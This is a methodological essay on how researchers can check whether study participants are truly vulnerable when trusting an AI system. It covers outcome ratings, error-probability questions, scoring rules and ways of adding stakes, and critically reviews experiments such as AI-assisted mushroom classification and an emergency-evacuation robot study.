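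The comparison is slightly different in many experiments, because a participant who rejects the AI's answer has to give their own and is paid on the same terms. If their own chance of being right is *q*, following the AI has the higher expected payoff when *p* is greater than *q*, whatever the sizes of *G* and *L*. Raising these amounts makes an error more unpleasant but gives the participant no new reason to prefer one answer to the other.

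The formula is useful mainly because the researcher has to state what they think *G* and *L* are, so the user can disagree.

### Asking the user

So far the table contains only the researcher's judgements. The first condition is about what the *user* considers unfavourable, so the researcher has to ask them. It is best to ask before they have used the AI, since a few good or bad recommendations might influence their answers.

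Before saying anything about risk, the researcher should ask an open question such as "What do you think could happen as a result of using this system, and would any of it matter to you?" In a useful answer, the user names an event, connects it to something the AI might do, and gives some sign of minding it. The officer might say that she'd be in trouble if she made bad loans on the model's advice. The volunteer might say only that he expects to finish in ten minutes. But a person who mentions no bad outcome may still regard several as bad. Someone who trusts the system unquestioningly, in Nguyen's sense, is unlikely to mention its failures unprompted.

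The researcher can then have the person rate each outcome in the table from "very bad for me" to "very good for me", with a neutral point. The table should also include good and harmless outcomes, since a list of only bad ones makes it obvious which answer the researcher wants. Each question should describe the outcome as if it had already happened: "The model gave a high score, you approved the loan, and the borrower stopped paying." Its likelihood belongs to the second condition, and mixing the two makes the answer ambiguous. A person might call a default "not a concern" because it wouldn't hurt her or because she thinks it will never happen.

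The words "for me" are important because almost anyone, including the volunteer, will agree that defaults are bad. He might mean that they are bad for banks. It helps to ask separately how bad the outcome would be for the respondent, how bad it would be for other people, and how much the respondent would mind on their behalf. A doctor who would be distressed by a patient's death has something to lose even if nobody ever blames her.

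Asking how much the person would pay to avoid an outcome measures the loss in the same units as the gain. Suppose the officer says she would pay £5,700 to avoid an otherwise certain default, because it would damage her reputation as well as her bonus. With *G* still at £300, her threshold rises from 0.9 to 5,700 / 6,000, or 0.95. If she believes the high scores are right 95% of the time, she would be indifferent about following them, although by the researcher's figures she should have been happy to lend.

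The question has to be about a loss that is certain to happen. If the researcher asks what the user would pay for a perfect check and she says £135, she may fear a 5% chance of losing £2,700 or a 50% chance of losing £270. Stated amounts are also easy to exaggerate, depend on how rich the person is, and make little sense to people who refuse to put a price on a patient's life. They are better for comparing one person's outcomes with each other than for comparing people.

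### Questionnaires about perceived risk

Existing scales remove the need to write new questions, but their scores are harder to interpret than ratings of particular outcomes. In their review of the role of risk in trust in automation, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker distinguish perceived situational risk from perceived relational risk. As the names suggest, situational risk comes from the circumstances, such as lending during a recession, and relational risk comes from dealing with a particular partner, such as this credit model. Stuck developed and validated scales for both in her doctoral thesis.

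In the limited research that the three reviewed, perceived situational risk affected whether people showed trust in the automation through their behaviour, while perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust. The second finding is a problem for using relational risk as an entry test, because the test would tend to exclude the people who trust the model most.

*Trust in Online Technology* reports a similar pattern from an experiment where people had to depend on a website's software agent to complete a task. The more risk they perceived, the less they trusted the agent and the less capable they thought it was. Correlations can't show whether risk reduces trust or whether the questions about risk partly measured people's opinion of the agent. A scale of situational risk seems safer for checking the first condition, although a low score can still mean either that the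 user wouldn't mind the outcome or that they think it's unlikely.

*Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale* (Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, 2019) treats perceived risk as one part of trust, along with competence and benevolence. Researchers have tested its scale on electronic voting, Apple's Siri and two imagined future technologies. *Factors Influencing Trust Assessment in Technology* uses a 12-item version to study how ready people in different cultures are to trust products such as WhatsApp. An 11-item version measures trust in robots that work alongside people. When 239 people completed it, a model with a single overall trust factor fitted their answers fairly well.

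These tests give some reason to think that the items belong together, but they don't show that respondents had anything to lose. The total score combines risk with competence and benevolence, so it can't show who saw a risk and who merely had a high opinion of the technology. A researcher who uses the scale to check for vulnerability should report the risk items separately.

### What trust questionnaires cover

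A researcher might consider replacing these checks with a trust questionnaire that already covers vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different multi-question questionnaires across the 32 papers that used one. They judged that eight focus mainly on vulnerability, eight focus mainly on positive expectations, and two, by Mayer and by McKnight, give equal weight to both. The scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which 11 of the papers used, also covers both, but five of its twelve items are about distrust. These descriptions cover 19 of the 21 questionnaires.

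The eight questionnaires about vulnerability do not necessarily establish that the respondent is vulnerable. One item from Madsen's human-computer trust scale, which *Supplementary Materials* reproduces, reads "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself". The volunteer can agree wholeheartedly, because he loses nothing by believing the system. Other questionnaires cover risk, but not risk to the respondent. In Schaefer's questionnaire about robots, for example, people estimate how often a robot will "protect people" and how often it will warn them of nearby risks.

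A questionnaire for pedestrians by Deb and colleagues comes closer to meeting the first condition. It includes the item "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" (fully autonomous vehicles) and another about whether respondents would feel comfortable if their child, spouse or parents crossed. These items link the vehicles to a harm that nearly everyone would mind. But respondents answer at a desk, and a low score could mean that they fear the vehicles or that they dislike crossing roads. A researcher would still have to ask how they regard the outcome itself.

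Participants may also complete a different version of a questionnaire from the one that was originally tested. Of the 32 papers, 19 had changed their questionnaire, eight of them by cutting questions, and none had validated the changes. If a researcher cuts the only questions about harm, readers may never know, since eight papers didn't report what they had changed. Single questions are worse in this respect. Vereschak and colleagues found 24, including one where participants rated their trust in an algorithm's predictions about speed dating.

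Later work has improved the measurement of trust more than the measurement of vulnerability. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of questionnaires about trust in automation, still describes the questionnaires' validation as highly variable. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale by Jian and colleagues in a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 people, who observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. Their answers fit two separate factors, trust and distrust, rather than the single scale that Jian and colleagues had proposed.

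This affects how researchers should score the item about a "harmful or injurious outcome", which is one of the five negative items. If they reverse those five and average all twelve, as some do, a participant who expects harm gets a lower trust score. Scoring trust and distrust separately at least avoids mixing the two. But the participants in this study were observing someone else's dealings with an AI, and observers don't normally lose anything when the AI fails. We don't know whether the same two factors would appear among people with money or health at risk.

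Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, instead built a new 16-item scale for non-experts, in six stages of development and validation. They developed it around medical support systems that use AI to predict cancer and other health problems, so the questions at least concern a setting where errors could do someone serious harm. A healthy respondent imagining a cancer prediction may still see nothing to gain or lose from it, whereas a patient awaiting results will certainly see something at stake. The researcher would have to interpret the same score differently for each, and so would need to check vulnerability separately here too.

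### Common mistakes

The most tempting mistake is for researchers to decide on the user's behalf which outcomes are unfavourable. Jacovi and colleagues did this openly when they sorted the ERASER datasets, which was reasonable for a rough illustration. But they classed some tasks as harmless because they knew of no bad outcome, and a participant might know of one. For instance, a teacher who used an AI to answer reading-comprehension questions could embarrass herself in front of a class if an answer was wrong. The opposite error, probably more common in experiments, is to pick a serious subject, such as credit or cancer, and assume that participants will find the AI's errors serious too.

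Sometimes the participant cares about a different outcome from the one the researcher intended. Suppose someone plays a doctor in an online experiment and loses 20p for each wrong treatment. The researcher lists the patient's death as unfavourable, but the patient is imaginary, and the participant may care only about the 20p. The first condition is met, because losing 20p is unfavourable, but the study is then about trust with 20p at stake. Asking participants to rate the patient's death and the lost money separately would show which outcome they mind. Some participants, perhaps nurses especially, may still care about the imaginary patient.

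Researchers can also mistake tedium for harm. An AI that summarises a dull 4,000-word report saves people time, which makes it useful and may well make them dependent on it. But they might not mind if the summary were wrong, because they may care more about finishing early.

Tedium counts as a loss when the AI's errors cause it. In three of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, participants had to wait a few seconds after every wrong decision, which can quickly become annoying. A participant who follows a wrong recommendation therefore loses something, even if it isn't much. The researcher can check whether errors cause the tedium by comparing the rows of the outcome table. If the person is equally bored whether the AI is right or wrong, the boredom comes from taking part in the study and doesn't belong in *L*.

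## Checking that the user regards both outcomes as realistic

An officer fails the second condition if she is sure that the model's scores are never wrong, or sure that they are worthless, no matter how much she would mind a default.

A participant in an experiment can fail in another way. He may think the model is often wrong and hate the idea of losing £5, but not believe that the researcher will take £5 from him. He loses money only if the model makes an error *and* the loss really follows, so the chance he gives to losing it is

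chance of an error × chance that the loss follows an error.

If a user thinks one score in five is wrong but sees only a 5% chance that the researcher would enforce the penalty, he puts his risk of being penalized at 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. A researcher who asks only about the model's errors will record 20%. The same problem arises with a promised bonus, so the researcher should ask separately how often the user expects the AI to be wrong and how likely he thinks the penalty or bonus is to be applied.

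### Asking for a number

The simplest question is "How likely is it, in per cent, that a high score from this model is wrong?" It takes a few seconds to answer, and the researcher can compare the answer directly with the accuracy above which the user gains on average by following the AI, *L* / (*G* + *L*). But many people aren't used to expressing doubts as percentages. Someone who says 50% may simply have no idea, and someone who says 0% may mean that errors never happen or that they are too rare to worry about.

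The researcher can ask for a frequency instead: "Of 100 applicants with a high score from this model, how many will fail to repay?" This clarifies which cases to consider, and four borrowers are probably easier to imagine than a 4% chance. But the question is about scores in general, so an officer can answer "four" and still feel certain about the score on her screen. That is acceptable if she only needs to recognise the risk in general, as the case of unquestioning trust suggests.

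A frequency question also forces people to round. An officer who thinks one score in 1,000 is wrong has to answer "none" or "one" out of 100. When errors are rare, a question about 1,000 or 10,000 cases is better. Anyone who still answers "none" should be asked, "Do you mean that it could never happen, or that it is very rare?"

People who have never thought about errors may make up a number in response to either kind of question. Researchers can identify some of them by offering the answer "I hadn't thought about it until now", but must then decide how to count them.

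What participants have seen or heard about the system also affects their answers. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023), 146 people judged whether tweets were offensive with help from a simulated AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and the screen showed an estimate of its accuracy. A participant in a study like this who says that ten suggestions in 100 will be wrong may just be repeating the figure on the screen, so the researcher should also ask whether the participant believes it.

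Vereschak and colleagues describe several experiments in which the system made no errors at first, so that participants would begin with positive expectations. A perfect start could also persuade some participants that the system cannot fail. A researcher who asks about errors only before the task begins will miss this change, so she should ask again just before she measures trust.

### Paying for honest estimates

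People have little reason to think hard about an estimate that costs them nothing, so a researcher may want to pay for accuracy. One method is the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose the participant starts with £2 and states a probability *r* that a particular score is wrong. If it is wrong, he loses £2 × (1 − *r*)². If it is right, he loses £2 × *r*². When he actually believes the probability is *q*, he expects to lose

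£2 × [*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²] = £2 × [(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

Only (*r* − *q*)² depends on what he says, and it is smallest when *r* equals *q*. So he does best on average by stating what he believes.

The rule gives a participant almost no reason to distinguish "rare" from "impossible", the distinction the vulnerability check most depends on. If he believes the chance of an error is 10% but says 0%, he loses an extra 2p on average. If he believes it is 1% and says 0%, he loses an extra fiftieth of a penny.

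A logarithmic rule penalizes this mistake much more heavily, since a person who says 0% and is wrong owes an unlimited amount. Nobody can collect that, so the researcher has to cap the loss or forbid the answer 0%, and forbidding it would hide the people she is looking for.

Paying for estimates has other disadvantages. Participants who dislike risk may move their answers towards 50% to make the two possible payments more equal, and then they seem to take errors more seriously than they do. The researcher also has to know whether the score was right, which is easy with old loans but may take years with new ones.

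The most serious problem with paying people for accurate estimates is that the payment itself gives them something at stake. A volunteer on a flat fee who bets that the model is accurate will now lose money if it isn't. So it seems better to pay a separate group for their estimates and check whether those estimates differ much from unpaid ones. If they don't, the main study can use unpaid questions.

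### The minimum acceptable probability

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked people how good the odds would have to be before they took a gamble. They called the answer the person's minimum acceptable probability, or MAP. Each decision maker could have $10 for certain or take a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. Different people faced three versions of this choice:

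| Version | What decides the outcome | Who else is affected | Decision makers | Mean MAP | Median MAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision problem | Chance | Nobody | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky Dictator game | Chance | A passive recipient | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | Another participant, the trustee | The trustee | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

In the last two versions, the other person received $10 if the decision maker refused the gamble, $15 if it went well for the decision maker and $22 if it went badly. Trustees therefore had a financial reason to choose the outcome that was bad for the decision maker, and 22 of the 31 did.

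The remaining nine, or 29%, rewarded the decision maker's trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser ran the trust game first so they could use the same probability in the other two versions, where they drew from 29 white and 71 black marbles. Decision makers did not know this probability when they stated their MAPs. Anyone whose MAP was higher than the actual probability received $10, and everyone else took the gamble.

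Under this rule, people have nothing to gain from misstating the lowest chance they would accept, since their answer can't change the odds. Suppose someone would accept any chance of at least 40% but says 60%. If the actual chance is 50%, she gets $10 although she would have preferred to gamble. If she instead says 20% and the actual chance is 30%, she has to take a gamble she doesn't want.

A person who cared only about the average payout, with $2 to lose and $5 to gain, would state a minimum acceptable probability (MAP) of *L* / (*G* + *L*) = 2/7, or about 0.29. The mean of 0.37 in the decision problem suggests some dislike of risk. Adding a passive recipient, as in the Risky Dictator game, made no significant difference. But when a trustee decided the outcome, the mean was 0.22 higher than in the Risky Dictator game, a statistically significant difference.

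Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute that gap to a "betrayal cost", an extra loss that people feel when another person lets them down. Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because the payoffs to both people were the same in the two games. Concern about the other person's income can't easily explain it either. Someone who values money in proportion to the amount would state a MAP of 0.54 only if she felt a betrayal cost of about $4, so that receiving $8 after a betrayal felt like receiving about $4.

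The researchers discuss other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control or having to judge a stranger. They admit that a MAP can't show which of the outcomes people value differently. They still favour betrayal as the explanation, because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had abused their trust. That evidence is indirect, and all the participants in this experiment were students. But Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, used the method in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States and again found that MAPs were generally higher when a person decided the outcome. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

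A researcher could adapt the method by putting an AI in the trustee's place. The researcher would ask the loan officer how many out of 100 high scores would have to be right before she would lend based on them, and how many out of 100 marbles would have to be white before she would accept a gamble with the same payoffs. A higher number for the scores would suggest that the officer minds being let down by the model more than bad luck. We can't assume a gap would appear, because the original trustees were people who profited by letting someone down, and a credit model makes no such profit.

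A researcher who measures the MAP still needs to ask what odds the user thinks she has, because the MAP only measures the odds she would accept. An officer may need 90 of every 100 high scores to be right, yet believe that all 100 are, or that none are.

The minimum acceptable probability (MAP) is more useful for checking the first condition. A person with a MAP of zero would take the gamble even if she were sure to get the bad outcome, so she can't mind it much compared with the safe option. A MAP between zero and one suggests that she prefers the good outcome to the safe option and the safe option to the bad outcome. This assumes that she understood the question, which can be difficult. In every session, one to three of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's decision makers failed a quiz about the rules at the first attempt, and the researchers did not continue until everyone had answered correctly. Online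 studies need a similar quiz.

For most studies, I suggest the frequency question, with the follow-up for people who answer "none". The MAP is worth the extra effort when the researcher wants to know why people avoid an AI they think is accurate.

### Where to set the limits

Jacovi and colleagues give no figure for "realistic", so a researcher who wants to sort people by their answers has to choose how low the estimated chance of error can be before an error no longer counts as realistic, and how high it can be before success no longer does.

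Using a single minimum for the perceived chance of loss in every study works badly when losses are rare but grave. With a minimum of 1%, a participant who sees a 5% chance of losing 20p passes, while a patient who sees a one-in-1,000 chance that an AI-planned treatment will kill her fails, although she has much more reason to feel vulnerable. If the researcher lowers the minimum to one in 10,000, the patient passes, but so does someone who sees a one-in-5,000 chance of losing 20p.

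The limit could instead fall as the loss grows. The researcher might count an outcome as realistic if its probability multiplied by the loss is at least 1p. The limit for a 20p loss is then 5%, but for the officer's £2,700 it is one in 270,000. Hardly anyone can tell a risk of that size from one ten times larger, and many people won't put a price on their life. For grave losses, it is probably better to ask whether the person thinks the event could really happen to them or only in theory, and whether they have done anything to prepare for it.

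The limit also depends on how often the person uses the system. An officer may think only one score in 1,000 is wrong. If she acts on 500 scores a year and the errors are independent, her chance of acting on at least one wrong score is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Her risk is below a 1% limit for a single score but far above it for a year's work. The question and the limit should therefore cover the same period, preferably the one over which the researcher wants to measure trust.

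The upper limit should be close to certainty. Vereschak and colleagues report that earlier studies treat an accuracy of 60% to 70% as the minimum for investigating trust, since a less accurate system is more likely to produce distrust. It would be a mistake to apply this minimum to the accuracy that participants believe a system has. An officer who thinks that only three scores in ten are right still regards success as realistic. She may well distrust the model, and excluding her will make people seem more trusting than they are.

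### When participants don't believe in the danger

Vereschak and colleagues point out that participants know researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. As an example, they cite a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. The paper they reference, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), describes a physical experiment with a robot.

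In the experiment Georgia Tech describes, a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each participant to a conference room, while a hidden researcher controlled it. In some cases the robot went into the wrong room first and circled twice. The participant then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The researchers had not told participants the study's true purpose.

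All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory studies in which the robot failed in other ways. In an interview published by WUSF (2016), Robinette said that 37 of 42 participants in total had followed the robot, two had stayed beside it and three had gone to the front door to ask what was happening. If that total includes the original 26, 11 of the other 16 followed it.

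The credibility rating casts doubt on the conclusion that people trust robots with their lives. If 1.5 is an average on a scale that starts at 1, at most one participant in six can have given a rating of 4 or more, which would mean that most of them found the emergency hard to believe. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that participants may have known they weren't in danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment.

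*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports a different result from online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. One experiment recruited 106 people and another 129, with time pressure from either a bonus for a quick exit or a deadline for surviving. An efficient robot could reach the exit in 30 seconds, while others took a roundabout 90-second route or stopped in a corner with no exit. Participants then chose whether to use the robot again in a second maze.

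In the on-screen experiment, reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and it correlated closely (0.745) with whether people chose to use the robot. In the smoke-filled building, however, everyone followed the robot regardless of how they had seen it perform.

The smoke and the alarm may have made people desperate enough to follow any guide. But the people in the building may also have seen nothing to lose by following, whereas those playing for a bonus could really miss it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, particularly because the 53% is based on what people said and the 26 out of 26 on what they did. Still, the comparison shows that a frightening setting does not necessarily meet the second condition better than a dull one with money at stake.

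In the online study, participants could agree or disagree that they trusted the robot, or answer "Trust was not involved in my decision". The researchers added the last option because some people in pilot studies thought that disagreeing meant they actively distrusted the robot. It also gives people who never believed in the risk a way to say so.

A researcher can check for disbelief more directly by asking participants what they thought was happening when the alarm went off, and then how likely a fire seemed *at that moment*. She should ask after the task but before revealing the deception. Asking earlier would make people suspicious, and asking later would invite them to claim they knew all along. Even then, some won't want to admit that a smoke machine fooled them, and others will say they believed it to please the researcher. If the consequence is a payment, there is no deception to protect,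 so the question can come before the task.

Presence questionnaires measure how far people felt they were inside a virtual environment rather than in a laboratory. Vereschak and colleagues cite findings from experimental economics suggesting that people in a sufficiently immersive environment may forget about the experiment and take risks more as they would in real life. But someone can feel entirely present on a virtual cliff and still know that she can't fall off it. A high presence score is therefore a reason to take her behaviour seriously, but it doesn't establish that she thought the harm could happen.

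### Sorting 100 participants

In an invented example, 100 participants use a credit model and lose money when they follow a wrong score. Before measuring trust, the researcher asks how much they would mind the loss and how many scores in 1,000 they think are wrong. She uses "impossible" as shorthand for any answer below 1% or above 99%.

| Result | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Would not mind the loss (fails the first condition) | 15 |
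| Would mind, but thinks an error impossible | 20 |
| Would mind, but thinks success impossible | 5 |
| Passes both conditions | 60 |

The researcher applied the first condition before the second. This order affects the counts in the rows but not the number who pass. Suppose four of the 15 people who would not mind the loss also think an error impossible. If she had started with the second condition, she would have counted 24 people who think an error impossible and 11 who fail for not minding the loss, and 60 would still pass. A report should state the order or give the number who fail both conditions.

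The table also assumes that everyone believes the researcher will enforce the losses. If ten of the 60 doubt this enough to put their chance of losing money below 1%, only 50 pass. Those ten need a separate row because the researcher can address their doubts by explaining the payments better, which wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the model is infallible.

The number who pass depends heavily on the lower limit. Suppose 12 of the 60 put the chance of an error between 1% and 5% and rate their trust at 6.5 out of 7 on average, while the other 48 average 4.5. With a limit of 1%, all 60 pass and their average is 4.9. With a limit of 5%, the 12 drop out and the average falls to 4.5, although no one's rating has changed.

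A researcher who has already seen the ratings could choose whichever limit gives the result she hoped for, perhaps without noticing. The danger is greater when she compares two groups. If explanations convince people that errors are rare, a higher limit will remove more of the most trusting participants from the group that saw explanations than from the other group, which could hide or even reverse a real difference. She should therefore write down the questions, the limits and the treatment of unclear answers before she collects any data. She can still report how the results change under other limits, as long as she says which one she chose in advance.

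## Putting something at stake in an experiment

Participants who lose nothing when the AI is wrong do not meet the first condition, so a researcher whose task is harmless has to add consequences. Money is the obvious choice, but researchers have also used delays, wasted effort, game points, imaginary victims and virtual heights. Some of these work much better than others.

### Ways of creating stakes

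| Stake | What it can contribute | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus for correct decisions | First condition, if participants see a missed bonus as a loss | The bonus is too small to notice, or feels like a prize they happened not to win. |
| Bonus with deductions for errors | First condition, since an error leaves them with less than they had | The money never felt like theirs, or they doubt that anyone will take it. |
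| Lost time | Both conditions, since a delay is annoying and starts at once | They look at their phones until it ends. |
| Lost effort | First condition, if they wanted their work to succeed | They enjoy the work anyway, or have already stopped trying. |
| Game points | First condition, for people who like to win | The points are worthless once the game ends. |
| Harm to an imagined third party | First condition, for people who care about the character | They know that nobody gets hurt. |
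| Written scenario | Neither condition by itself, though it explains what could go wrong | They report what they think someone in that position would feel. |
| Immersive simulation | First condition, and perhaps the second while the danger feels real | They remember that they are safe. |

Vereschak and colleagues note that economists often pay participants for performance because it discourages random guessing, except when the task is too complicated. They warn that participants may ignore a bonus that is too small, while one that is too large can put them under unnecessary pressure.

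How the researcher pays the bonus also affects whether participants notice it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) quotes a study that picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. With 20 predictions, each error would have only a one-in-20 chance of costing the participant the bonus. That makes the loss less realistic, although $1 is easier to notice than 5 cents for each correct prediction.

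Deducting money for wrong answers can produce the same payments as rewarding correct ones. Suppose one group starts with nothing and earns 20p for each correct answer to 20 questions, while another starts with £4 and loses 20p for each wrong answer. Anyone who gets 15 right leaves with £3 in either group. The deduction is supposed to help because people tend to mind losing money more than failing to gain it. But it adds something only if the second group feels that the £4 was theirs, and people who received it two minutes earlier may not. Having them earn the money in a preliminary task may help.

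A researcher can put participants' time at stake by making them wait after each error, or by telling them that poor performance will prolong the session. Participants can see a delay happening, so they have little reason to doubt it. But if they earn an hourly wage for the extra time, some may be happy to stay. Participants can also lose effort. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of someone who works on a puzzle for a long time and then loses.

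Points, imaginary victims and written scenarios cost almost nothing and can represent losses that no researcher could impose. Points can become a real stake if the researcher exchanges them for money at a rate participants know in advance.

A loss in virtual reality is somewhere between a real loss and an imaginary one. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* presents a virtual environment where people work at different heights and can fall if they make a mistake. A test of whether the environment manipulated risk as intended found medium to large effects. Researchers can change how far a person would fall without changing the chance of a mistake, which is hard to do with most real dangers. People may be afraid even if they know they can't really fall, but their fear is relevant to trust in an AI only if following its bad advice could make them fall in the virtual environment.

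### What happened when researchers varied the risk

If trust depends on having something to lose, changing the possible loss might change how people rate or use an AI. Three recent experiments bear on this, but two changed only imaginary losses, and the third used money in a way that gave participants little reason to act differently.

In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with explanations from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. For each of 20 more mushrooms, they then chose whether to decide themselves or delegate the decision to the AI, without seeing its answer. The researchers call the share of decisions a participant delegated "demonstrated trust". They compare it with "perceived trust", which participants reported on a five-step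 scale from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model".

Participants earned 15 points for a correct answer. For a wrong one, they lost 25 points in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group, whether the wrong answer was their own or the AI's. The researchers said that performance could change the £2.50 payment by up to £2.

The larger penalty made no significant difference to either measure (*p* = 0.147 for delegation and 0.101 for ratings). The published sums of squares imply that risk accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in delegation and 0.8% in ratings, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 4% of the variation, so they could easily have missed a small one. Risk and the type of explanation together had a barely significant effect on ratings (*p*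 = 0.047), but follow-up comparisons found no significant differences between groups.

It would be a mistake to conclude that risk doesn't matter to trust, because the penalty gave participants no reason to change who decided. When they decided for themselves, they were wrong 44.8% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the average points per mushroom are:

| Who decides | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 25 |
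| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | 15 × 0.552 − 10 × 0.448 = 3.8 | 15 × 0.552 − 25 × 0.448 = −2.9 |
| AI | 15 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 10 | 15 × 0.8 − 25 × 0.2 = 7 |

Delegating was the much better choice in both groups, because the AI was right more often than the participants and both options paid on the same terms. Participants still decided for themselves in 65% of cases, although 88.8% of them said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They may have overestimated their own ability or preferred making their own mistakes.

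By the end, most participants reported a tendency to trust the model. The researchers conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are fundamentally different and should be studied separately. The experiment can't show whether risk widens or narrows the gap between what people said and what they did. It had no group without a penalty, though the researchers plan to add one, and they don't report asking whether a 25-point penalty felt riskier than a 10-point one.

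de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, also used mushrooms, but the danger was to a character in a game. They recruited 215 people and analysed the answers of 211, each of whom played two games of up to 12 mushrooms. In one game the AI's recommendations came from a model with 96% accuracy, and in the other from a model with 60% accuracy. In the high-risk version, one poisonous mushroom made the character ill and a second killed it. In the low-risk version, the character fell ill only after three. Everyone received £2.50, whatever happened to the character.

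Risk made no significant difference to ratings of the good AI, but the poor AI was rated lower when the risk was high. On an average of eight qualities such as reliability and competence, the poor AI scored 3.68 out of 7 in the high-risk group and 4.41 in the low-risk group. On a direct question about trust, the scores were 2.93 and 3.98. The interaction between risk and the AI's performance was fairly small. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.047 for the eight qualities and 0.028 for the direct question. For the AI's performance, it was 0.46 for the eight qualities.

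Although ratings fell, participants followed the AI's recommendations about equally often in both risk groups (partial eta squared 0.003). With the poor AI, they followed 79% in the high-risk group and 81% in the low-risk group. Near the end of each game, the researchers also asked participants whether they would delegate the next decision to the AI. When the AI was poor, fewer participants said yes in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group. The published statistic (chi-squared = 9.52, *p* = 0.002) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 if all 211 participants answered.

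The compliance figure may combine two opposite changes. When poison is more dangerous, a participant has more reason to ignore the advice "eat this" and to follow the advice "avoid this". Since the researchers counted the share of all recommendations each person followed, these changes could cancel out. Someone who delegates also gives up the chance to look at the mushroom and reject a recommendation that seems wrong, so delegation may be more sensitive to risk than compliance.

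Some participants may have given the AI lower ratings because they had just lost the game, rather than because they had felt vulnerable while using it. They rated the AI after playing, and in the high-risk version two pieces of bad advice could kill the character. The researchers don't report asking participants how much risk they felt. A rating taken before the first poisonous mushroom would have helped to separate the two explanations.

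*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the severity of the AI's errors in simulated baggage screening. The analysis covered 280 people, who each checked 39 X-ray images. The AI was right about the first 12, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. For some participants, all three errors were false alarms, in which the AI reported a weapon or tool that wasn't there. For others, they were misses, which would be more dangerous at a real airport.

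Participants received $8 plus 15 cents for each correct detection. They could open a bag to learn for certain what was inside, but then had to wait ten seconds for the next one. The average session took about 29 minutes, so ten seconds were worth about 4.6 cents at the base pay rate. At that rate, opening the bag was worthwhile only if a participant thought the chance of a wrong answer was above 4.6 / 15, or about 31%.

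Among the 232 participants who saw explanations both before and after the errors, the odds of opening a bag during the errors were 3.4 times as high for false alarms as for misses (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.1). Participants who had encountered misses later agreed with the AI slightly more often than those who had encountered false alarms (odds ratio 1.21, interval 1.004 to 1.46). They also rated its integrity higher and considered it less harmful, even though misses were supposedly the more serious error.

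However, a miss was worse than a false alarm only for imaginary passengers. Both cost the participant 15 cents. Participants could also see a picture explaining a false alarm, but only a sentence explaining a miss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures made false alarms easier to examine, which could account for much of the difference. They surveyed participants about perceived risks and benefits at the end, but their main results don't compare perceived risk between the two groups. The study provides some evidence about types of error, but very little about whether people behave differently when they have more to lose.

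Studies that varied payments also give mixed evidence. Kaur and colleagues cite one that found that rewards affected overreliance, and another that found that the amount at stake, at least within a limited range, had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model. They caution that such studies used different tasks and measured different things.

### The Incentive-Tuning framework

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on decisions people make with help from AI, all with participants from crowdsourcing platforms. They found that researchers mostly chose incentive amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained them. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and only five discussed how the researchers had described the incentives to participants.

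The review's payment counts need a correction. It lists 83 papers with base pay, 52 with a bonus, 47 with both and 88 with at least one. It also lists 41 papers that mention only base pay and five that mention only a bonus, but 47 + 41 + 5 is 93, not 88. The number with only base pay should be 83 − 47, or 36, which brings the total to 88. The review also reports that eight papers mention nothing about incentives, although subtracting those 88 from the 97 papers leaves nine. Perhaps one paper discusses incentives without describing any payment.

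About 37% of the papers, by the corrected figure, describe a base payment and no bonus. Even when there is a bonus, participants might not lose it if the AI makes an error, since some researchers pay bonuses for completing an optional survey.

To encourage more careful design, Kaur and colleagues propose a framework with five steps:

1. *Identify the purpose.* The researcher states what the payment should achieve, such as fair compensation, more effort or a sense of stakes, and which behaviour it should encourage.
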